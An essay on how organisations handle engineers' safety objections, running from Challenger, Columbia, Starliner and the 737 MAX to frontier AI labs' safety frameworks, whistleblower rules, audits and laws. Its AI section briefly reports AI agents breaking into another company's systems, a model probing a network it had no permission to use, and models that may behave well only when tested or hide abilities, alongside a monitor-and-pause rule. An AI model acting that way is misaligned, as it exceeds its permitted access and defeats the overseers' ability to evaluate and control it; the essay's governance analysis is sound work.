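### Challenger

A contractor, Morton Thiokol, supplied the space shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a back-up, sealed each joint against burning gas. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that Challenger would launch the next morning at about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C) and hot gas had blown past some of them.

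The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs that evening's teleconference between Thiokol, the launch site in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that cold rubber would fill the gap more slowly, like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the primary seal was too slow, the back-up might not work either. When someone asked him to quantify the risk, he said he didn't have the data. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended not launching below 53°F.

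Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, replied that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and was away for thirty.

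During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went on arguing, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Thiokol's senior manager in the room told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, none of whom had spoken in favour of launching. When the call resumed, the managers reported that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and recommended a launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

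Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and he did not notice the change until days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have met this demand. Five of the six comparable joints held during the launch, so even an engineer who was right about the danger could not have proved beforehand that a given seal would fail.

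The people with the final say on the launch never heard the argument. A Marshall manager had suggested telling the shuttle programme's manager in Houston, but his superior decided not to. Mulloy thought the matter should be settled at his own level because no launch rule was being broken. Marshall's director heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it, and he saw a fax signed by a Thiokol vice president. He and the launch director later testified that they would have objected if they had known more. They had good reason to say so after the accident, but a warning from most of the contractor's engineers would have been hard to ignore.

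### Whether anyone broke the rules

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer. After years of archival research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had followed NASA's rules, which the engineers largely accepted too. Seals had come back damaged since 1981. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage together and judged it acceptable, which made slightly worse damage seem normal the next time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, Boisjoly lost the argument because engineers in NASA's culture were expected to support their objections with numbers, and he had only observations.

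Some of the testimony supports her. Boisjoly himself had accepted a written rationale for flying with imperfect seals, and he said he would never deny managers the right to decide after hearing an engineer. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier flights. But Marshall's managers questioned Thiokol's advice to wait more than its later advice to launch. They spent nearly two hours on the advice to wait, and the conference ended about 15 minutes after Thiokol returned with the advice to launch.

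The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the managers knowingly gave in to a customer, NASA needed better managers. If Vaughan is right, honest managers would have made a similar decision, so NASA needed to change what counted as a reason to stop a launch. Lund's testimony fits Vaughan's account better, because he describes the burden of proof shifting without anyone deciding to shift it.

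Thiokol could have made a better analysis that night by including the flights without seal damage. Its charts concentrated on the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. Across all flights, seals had been damaged on three of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. A manager could have asked for that comparison without knowing anything about rubber.

*Reflections on safety* recounts Feynman's finding that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

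### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA's engineers again had to prove danger before managers would act. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. Over the following days, they tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes.

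According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, none of the three requests for pictures of the shuttle went through the channel that the mission's managers recognised. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, heard that somebody had asked the Air Force for help getting pictures. She asked several senior colleagues whether they had a requirement for them. None did, and she cancelled the request without consulting the engineers assessing the damage. The engineers were then told to show a mandatory need, which they could hardly do without the pictures.

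The engineers instead used a computer model called Crater, which was calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than this piece. They passed on its results with caveats that shrank at each briefing. Rodney Rocha, a leader of the assessment team, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it. He later told ABC News that he had felt too low in the organisation to press Ham. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

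Ham never learned what the engineers wanted to say, so she did not rule that they were mistaken. She had also remarked that the crew could do little about damage to the wing. NASA later concluded, in work for the Board, that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had known of the damage early enough, though a rescue would have been difficult and risky. Requesting pictures would have taken little effort, so demanding a strong justification for it made even less sense than demanding one for postponing a launch.

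### Technical authority

The Board recommended taking control of technical requirements away from the managers responsible for schedule and cost. NASA did this by appointing technical authorities, people outside those managers' chain of command whose approval is needed on technical safety questions. They cover engineering, safety, and health, and the programmes they check do not fund them.

At NASA, a programme manager who wants to fly a valve that falls short of a safety requirement cannot grant the exception alone. The engineering authority must agree that the case is technically sound, and the safety authority must agree that the risk is acceptable. If astronauts would bear the risk, they or their representatives must consent to it. If the manager and an authority disagree, each takes the dispute to their own superiors, and it can go up to NASA's administrator.

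NASA also created a formal dissent process. People can accept a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and jointly present them to the next level of management. NASA prefers to resolve a dissent before acting, but a manager may accept the risk of proceeding before it is resolved. The agency can also ask its Engineering and Safety Center, founded in 2003, for independent tests.

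Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both recorded their opposition to launching because foam might still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator and himself an engineer, overruled them. He reasoned that if the shuttle was damaged, the crew could wait on the space station for rescue. The two officials did not appeal because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. The flight's success does not prove that Griffin was right, but he knew who disagreed and why, and he took responsibility publicly. His predecessors in 1986 did not know that engineers had objected to launching Challenger.

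### Starliner

NASA faced a harder test in 2024, when it had to decide whether two astronauts should return from the space station in Starliner, the capsule that had taken them there. Boeing had built Starliner under NASA's Commercial Crew Program, through which the agency buys transport from companies instead of designing the spacecraft. On 6 June, five thrusters stopped working as the capsule approached the station, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

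The thrusters' behaviour puzzled Boeing and NASA for weeks. Boeing said publicly that it was confident the capsule could bring the crew back. Some NASA engineers were not, and in August NASA decided to return Starliner empty and bring the astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule. It said the uncertainty and the lack of agreement among experts did not meet its standards for human spaceflight. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, was a lawyer and former senator who could not have settled an argument about thruster valves, but he did not have to, because NASA treated the unresolved disagreement as a reason not to put people aboard.

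The capsule landed safely in September, though another thruster failed on the way down and left its system with no margin for another failure. On this evidence, the structure built after Columbia worked, because dissent reached top managers and they treated doubt as a reason not to take the risk.

NASA's own investigators were much more critical in their report, which was released in February 2026 and summarised by SpaceQ (2026). They found that staff saw the leaders of the Commercial Crew Program and Boeing as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissenting views. Roles overlapped, so it was unclear who had authority to decide. NASA staff outside the programme felt shut out of important decisions, while those inside it felt overwhelmed by outsiders' advice. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) adds that people yelled in meetings. Writing the day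 after the report appeared, Michael Roberto (2026), who studies how organisations play down ambiguous threats, thought that many of the difficulties he had found in an earlier failed mission had returned.

Jared Isaacman, Nelson's successor, said NASA had let its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering decisions (NASA, 2026). The agency reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, more than a year and a half later.

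The investigation also found that NASA's hands-off contract had limited what its engineers could learn about Starliner's development. A dissent process cannot correct this weakness, because independent experts cannot object to a flaw in a design they have not seen enough of. The propulsion system had lacked the required back-up for leaving orbit since early in its design, and nobody identified this until shortly before the crewed launch.

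NASA and Boeing had an earlier warning when Starliner's uncrewed test went wrong in 2019. NASA then reported that reviewers had found organisational problems, and Boeing promised to strengthen its engineering board's authority. The later findings suggest that any improvement at Boeing or NASA was not enough.

NASA seems to have reached a defensible decision on Starliner through a process that treated many of its people badly. The formal right to dissent probably helped, but it did not make managers want to hear objections. Engineers who remember the shouting may be less willing to speak up next time, so the process could weaken the agency even if it worked this time.

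### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when the people meant to check a company independently work for that company. Two of the airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The FAA does not have enough staff to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that the design meets regulations. Boeing's authorised engineers know the aircraft well, but they owe a duty to the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

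In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House of Representatives' transportation committee published these figures in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX. The survey covered more than that aircraft, so it cannot establish that pressure caused the flaw in MCAS.

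The committee also found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, but Boeing did not change the design. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

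*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing also argued to regulators that a system similar to MCAS had worked well in a military tanker. The tanker's version compared two sensors, whereas MCAS used one at a time. A non-technical leader could have understood this difference if anyone had pointed it out.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of both crashes, was an aerospace engineer, so the company's troubles in this case do not fit very well with the frequent explanation that executives from finance were to blame. His training could not help him judge the warning because it never reached him. The FAA had a similar problem. The committee reported that managers there had overruled several specialists, who thought that fragments from a failing engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cable.

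Congress responded in 2020 with a law that prohibited interference with employees acting for the FAA and set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, after reviewing thousands of pages and interviewing more than 250 people. It found a disconnect between what senior managers and other employees said about safety. Boeing had several ways to report a concern, but employees found them confusing and some doubted that anonymous reports would stay anonymous. Many preferred to go to their own manager, who might also control their pay and promotion.

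Boeing had reorganised the employees who act for the FAA so that fewer managers could interfere with them. The panel thought this an improvement but concluded that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about salary and the order of layoffs. Changing reporting lines therefore does not make experts fully independent if someone with a stake in their answer still controls their pay.

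### INPO's ratings

Many chief executives of electricity companies have been lawyers or accountants, and they may run coal plants, power lines and a billing department as well as a reactor. INPO, the nuclear industry's own institute, gives them an outside opinion they can understand without engineering knowledge.

About every two years, INPO sends roughly twenty people to a plant for two weeks. Some are INPO staff and others work at competing companies' plants, so they can recognise good work and know where people hide problems. They watch crews operate the plant, read records and interview staff. The team then presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

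Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO gathered the industry's chief executives once a year and showed them every plant's rating by name. Even an executive who could not have assessed a maintenance programme could see when most of the others in the room ran better plants. The companies also had reason to care about one another's ratings, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The industry's insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, which adds financial pressure to the embarrassment.

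INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board condemning the company's management, and the chief executive soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant, so INPO probably could not have succeeded without the NRC's backing.

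The reports are confidential, which probably makes plants more candid, but outsiders cannot tell how often INPO rates a plant too generously. Its evaluations did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Since 1980, unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors have fallen from several a year per reactor to less than one. INPO may deserve part of the credit, but over the same period the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience.

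A rating also covers a whole plant and is issued about every two years. A chief executive can learn from it that engineers at one site struggle to get problems fixed, but cannot use it to settle whether an engineer is right today about a particular crack.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks face such disputes when they decide whether to trust a mathematical model. A model might estimate how many borrowers will default or how much a set of trades could lose. The executives who rely on it usually cannot check the mathematics, and the people who built it, or whose bonuses depend on the trades, want it approved.

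The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, addressed this problem for US banks. Its central idea was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer paid to approve models lacks the right incentives, one who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one whom the trading desk can ignore lacks influence.

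On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, as the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but is less demanding of banks.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change |
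| Who checks a model | Generally staff who did not build or use it and have no stake in the result | No fixed structure; the rigour of the review matters more |
| How often | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Which banks | All those the regulators supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |

Regulators will not criticise banks merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls for them. *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*, an article on Risk.net, reports that a large industry group had lobbied to get rid of the 2011 guidance, while banks' own model risk managers wanted to keep it. The managers had an obvious interest in keeping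 rules that gave them influence, but they need influence, among other things, to challenge effectively.

The regulators' older guidance did not always produce effective challenge. In January 2012, nine months after it was issued, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of a portfolio of credit trades in London. The portfolio had been exceeding its risk limit. The bank later found that its reviewers had been pressed to finish quickly and may have missed flaws as a result. Staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The trades lost about $6 billion. The reviewers were competent to find such a mistake, but the people who needed their approval could hurry them.

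The three requirements also help explain the engineering cases. Boisjoly knew the seals as well as anyone but could not make his managers act. Boeing's authorised employees had expertise and, on paper, considerable influence, but their careers depended on Boeing. Engineers at Naval Reactors had an easier task because Rickover, their leader, could judge their arguments himself.

### What a non-technical leader can check

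A leader who cannot tell whether an engineer is right can still find out what each side has to prove. On the night before the Challenger launch in 1986, the useful question was whether the booster had been tested at the temperature expected the next day. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that the booster was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this figure applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which would stay warm enough. McDonald called that reading absurd, because so much propellant would hardly cool even in air far below zero. The dispute was partly technical, but a layman could see that nobody claimed to have tested the whole joint at the expected 26°F.

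Similar questions would have helped in the later cases. Columbia's managers could have asked whether anyone had tested Crater on debris of that size, and Boeing's could have asked what would happen if one sensor failed. An answer of "we don't know" should count against going ahead, but managers need not wait for complete certainty, since no shuttle would ever have flown on those terms. They could instead apply the NRC's principle, that whoever wants to proceed must show it is safe, to anything beyond what the organisation has already tested.

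Who should bear the burden of proof is less obvious when stopping is also dangerous. Starliner's crew had a safe place to stay and another way home, so NASA could treat doubt as a reason to wait. If the station had been leaking air, anyone arguing to keep the astronauts there would have had to prove their case too.

A leader can also check whether anyone objected and what happened to the objection. Marshall's director heard that Thiokol's concern had been resolved. If he had asked who raised it and telephoned that person, Boisjoly could have told him that he still opposed the launch. Asking a large meeting whether anyone objects is a poor substitute, as the silence at the end of the teleconference shows. Writing dissent down helps only if the record reaches someone who can act on it. When a leader is told that everyone now agrees, he or she should ask what new evidence changed their minds.

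Finally, the leader can ask whether a qualified reviewer with nothing to gain from the decision has examined the objection. The reviewer must have seen the data, which NASA's engineers often had not done in Starliner's case, and must not depend on the project's managers for pay or promotion, as Boeing's authorised employees did. The leader can also ask what the reviewer has stopped or changed in the past year. If the answer is nothing, the reviewer probably has too little influence or is not looking hard enough, though the project may be in excellent shape.

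Independent experts can be wrong, and these checks will sometimes delay a safe project. They also depend on people answering honestly. But none of the checks requires the leader to understand O-rings, and any one of them would probably have postponed the Challenger launch in 1986.

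## What AI labs have put in writing, and the arguments about borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

Frontier AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems. Their managers decide whether to start or continue training a model, whether the lab's own staff may use it, and whether to release it. An objector might say that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that it behaves well only when it detects a test. Such disputes are often harder to settle than the ones NASA's managers ruled on, which were about rubber seals and foam that engineers can test.

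### How technical the leaders are

Few leaders of AI labs have backgrounds like those of the lawyers and accountants who have run electricity companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a doctorate in physics and used to lead research at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and shared a Nobel Prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

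The other three chief executives are not researchers. Sam Altman of OpenAI left a computer science degree to found a start-up and later ran a firm that invests in start-ups. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the first version of Facebook as a student. Elon Musk of xAI has degrees in physics and economics and has spent his career running engineering companies. But all three have specialists close by. When OpenAI halted some of its work in August 2026, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, and its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, were among those who explained the decision, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

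Whether AI labs have non-technical leaders depends on the question being decided, as it did at Boeing. Amodei can follow an argument about how a model learned something, but he would need a virologist to tell him whether the model's laboratory advice would work. On some questions, such as whether a model is hiding an ability, even the experts may not yet have a reliable test comparable to the calculations Rickover could check to settle an argument.

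Expert leaders can also recreate the steep authority gradient found in some cockpits. A young researcher may hesitate to correct someone who helped invent the field's methods, much as the first officer at Lubbock trusted a captain whom colleagues called a guru. A lab can therefore have a steep authority gradient on the questions its leader understands and a leader who lacks technical expertise on the others.

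Some of the people who oversee these leaders know less about AI than they do. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, appoints some of the company's directors, and most of the trustees have come from fields such as global health and national security. By contrast, the chair of the safety committee on OpenAI's board, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning.

### Who can stop a run or a release

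The labs publish their rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies handle risk.

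OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without consulting the group, though the board's safety committee can reverse it.

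This is much like the NRC's arrangement for dissent, in which a panel advises and an executive decides. It gives the advisers less power than NASA gives its technical authorities, whose approval a programme manager needs.

The Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues scored left decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving training and release. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to check them. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who took the post in 2024, co-founded the company and leads its science. He has the competence and influence that bank regulators wanted from a reviewer, but as a co-founder he almost certainly has a stake in the result.

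The table sets out what the five frameworks contained when Stelling and colleagues scored them.

| Lab | Who decides | Who advises | Who can overrule | How staff report breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | The board's safety committee | A policy for raising concerns, but no promise in the framework against retaliation |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff and outside experts, at the company's discretion | Nobody named; the board and the Trust receive the reports | Anonymously to the officer, or to the board if the report is about the officer, with protection from retaliation |
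| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Not set out | Not set out | Little or nothing |
| Meta | A leadership team | Outside experts "where relevant" | Not set out | Little or nothing |
| xAI | Not clearly set out | Not set out | Not set out | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats |

A company with a gap in the table may still have such an arrangement. Google, for example, has complaint channels that cover all its staff. But an employee or regulator needs to be able to find a rule to hold a lab to it.

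Some of these rules have since changed. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. In an update to their assessment, Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic had at least explained its reasons at length. xAI had earlier weakened its framework without a similar explanation. In February 2025 it promised that outside testers would try to defeat its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might show such testers its unredacted documents.

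OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the meantime, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it and another before the public can. These reviews look like the gates on a landing approach, but OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves it unclear whether the group has to see every case. It is also unclear who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

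### A rule that stops work by default

OpenAI's most interesting borrowing, whether or not the company saw it as one, is a time limit. OpenAI announced new controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, after some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the details of the limit.

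Suppose that at 14:00 an automated monitor notices a model probing a network it has no permission to use. OpenAI aims to send an alert by 14:30. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to safety, security and research staff, who then have thirty minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot by 15:00, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

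Like the two-challenge rule, this treats the lack of a good answer as a reason to act. It also puts the burden of proof where the NRC wants it, since nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. A manager with no technical training could tell whether the half-hour had passed. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

The rule is narrower than a pilot's right to call for a go-around. An automated alert has to trigger it, so a worried researcher cannot. It covers security breaches but not, for instance, a dispute over whether a test was good enough. An hour is also a long time for software that works much faster than people.

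OpenAI has also applied its written thresholds. On 7 August it decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it extended the monitoring rule to all of the model's work with tools. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

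OpenAI took 25 days to move from "might" to "has", whereas a first officer can read an airspeed in a second. The company tightened its controls at the "might" stage, before it was certain. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Glaese told reporters that staff would be unable to proceed until the new requirements were met.

These pauses are evidence that a leading lab can stop expensive work. But they came after a serious incident, and the leaders who ordered them could have chosen not to.

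### Breaches and disagreements

Of the five labs, Anthropic made the most detailed promises to people who report that the company has broken its own rules. It promised to let them report anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly criticising it over safety. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90 per cent for encouraging people to speak up, and xAI 75 per cent. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but did not promise to protect people who used it from retaliation.

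But a channel for reporting breaches does not help someone who thinks the company is following its rules but making a mistake. Suppose an Anthropic researcher believes the standard tests have missed a dangerous ability. If her colleagues ran every test the policy requires, she has no breach to report. Boisjoly was in the same position in 1986. Mulloy saw no reason to take the engineers' objection higher, because no launch rule was being broken.

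Anthropic promised to seek feedback from staff before a release and to pass it to the Trust along with its report on safeguards, which would put her view on record with people outside management. But as Stelling and colleagues describe the five frameworks, none contains a formal dissent process that requires someone to answer her in writing.

The NRC's non-concurrence process is one of the easier things to copy. A lab could let any researcher who worked on a model's evaluation file a written objection, and could require whoever approves the release to reply before it goes ahead. The NRC's new target of two to three weeks for non-concurrences might be bearable even in a fast-moving company. However, the NRC's staff surveys suggest that people may not trust such a process for years.

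### What the low scores mean

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture. The researchers scored what the frameworks contained, not how people behaved, so the low scores don't show that few people at these companies care about risk. xAI received 50 per cent partly because it might survey its employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic received the same score for compulsory training in information security. Neither measure has much to do with whether a junior engineer can correct a senior one.

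Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. They took most of their criteria from an earlier proposal, whose lead author also worked on the assessment, so they were marking the companies against a standard the companies had never agreed to.

The scores for particular arrangements are more useful, since a framework either includes a committee or an auditor or it does not. Seven companies scored 10 per cent or lower on having someone whose job was to challenge management, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, clearly gave a board committee a role in risk decisions. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

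### Laws already in force

California has gone furthest in the United States with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vague commitments, because a company that says it "may" do something can hardly violate its framework by not doing it.

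SB 53 also protects employees who report their company's activities if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

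But this protection covers only people whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who works on a product and happens to find a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

Large developers must also give the employees covered by SB 53 an anonymous way to report internally. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, and tell its directors about the reports at least quarterly. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring safety listening. It would have made it harder for a concern like Boisjoly's to stop short of senior management, but monthly updates are far too slow for a concern raised the night before a launch.

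The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risks. They can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code's listed signs of a healthy risk culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it.

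### What the labs and the White House have promised

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Other checks depend on the companies' goodwill.

On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts working inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at each nuclear plant and can investigate problems without waiting for the owner to report them. The inspectors' power comes from the NRC's authority to shut the plant. An evaluator invited by a lab can leave or, if the contract allows it, publish a criticism.

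*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says outside auditors should examine how a company makes its safety decisions as well as how its models behave, and should be able to read governance records and interview staff. Interviews let auditors hear objections that managers have reported as resolved. The paper also says that auditors should disclose their financial ties, that companies should not be able to shop around for a lenient auditor, and that people should have to wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit.

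Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI labs. The first is the best that anyone does today. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do third- or fourth-level audits. Most outside assessments today use only public information and products that anyone can try. When developers give assessors confidential material, it is usually under a private contract, and the developers can have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage works at an institute that promotes such audits.

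On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including all five labs or their owners, signed a White House accord on what it called super intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. If all the signatories carried it out, it would fill several of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. But Anthropic's promise to pause was also voluntary, and the company later dropped it.

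Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, attacked it after the text leaked. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington. The government would have to show that the danger was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less drastic would work. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

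The draft would also stop states from requiring published safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin thinks this would undo most of the laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft lists the power to halt a dangerous model among the state powers to be removed, but because of a drafting gap, states would keep that power under the current text.

This writes into law the problem Lund faced the night before the Challenger launch. The people who want to stop have to prove that a technology even its makers cannot fully test is about to cause a disaster. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has a reason to fear a broad federal power, because parts of the administration are hostile to the company and might abuse that power. He suggests leaving the power with the states, or letting state attorneys general go to the same court. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled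 the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states.

### The case for borrowing

David Manheim, an AI risk and policy researcher, argued in 2023 that AI needs a safety culture because other safeguards depend on one. In his view, audits and standards help people who already care about safety to pursue it well, but in companies where people do not care, audits turn into box-ticking and some firms cheat, as carmakers did with emissions tests. He also thought that shared norms had transformed other industries, and that they make careless companies easier to spot.

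The people who run a model's tests are likely to notice a problem before any executive or regulator does. They also have bargaining power that first officers lack. Wiblin argues that labs respond to criticism partly because they fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that leading experts can choose their employer and do move when they think a company is not serious about safety. But a researcher who resents a pause can also leave and carry on the same work at a rival, so mobility gives the most influence to whatever the most sought-after staff believe.

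Another argument is that executives can apply many of the written practices of aviation and nuclear power without being technical experts. They can enforce a deadline, insist that a reviewer's pay does not depend on the project, or ask whether an objector has had a reply. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent. Anthropic scored 49, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. The researchers suggest that the labs have not adopted governance methods that already exist, whereas the methods for measuring AI risk may still have to be invented.

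### Limits nobody has agreed

Aviation's challenge rules rely on numbers, such as 20 knots over the reference speed. AI labs have few equivalents. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. This leaves a researcher who objects saying "I think this is too dangerous", which published limits are meant to avoid.

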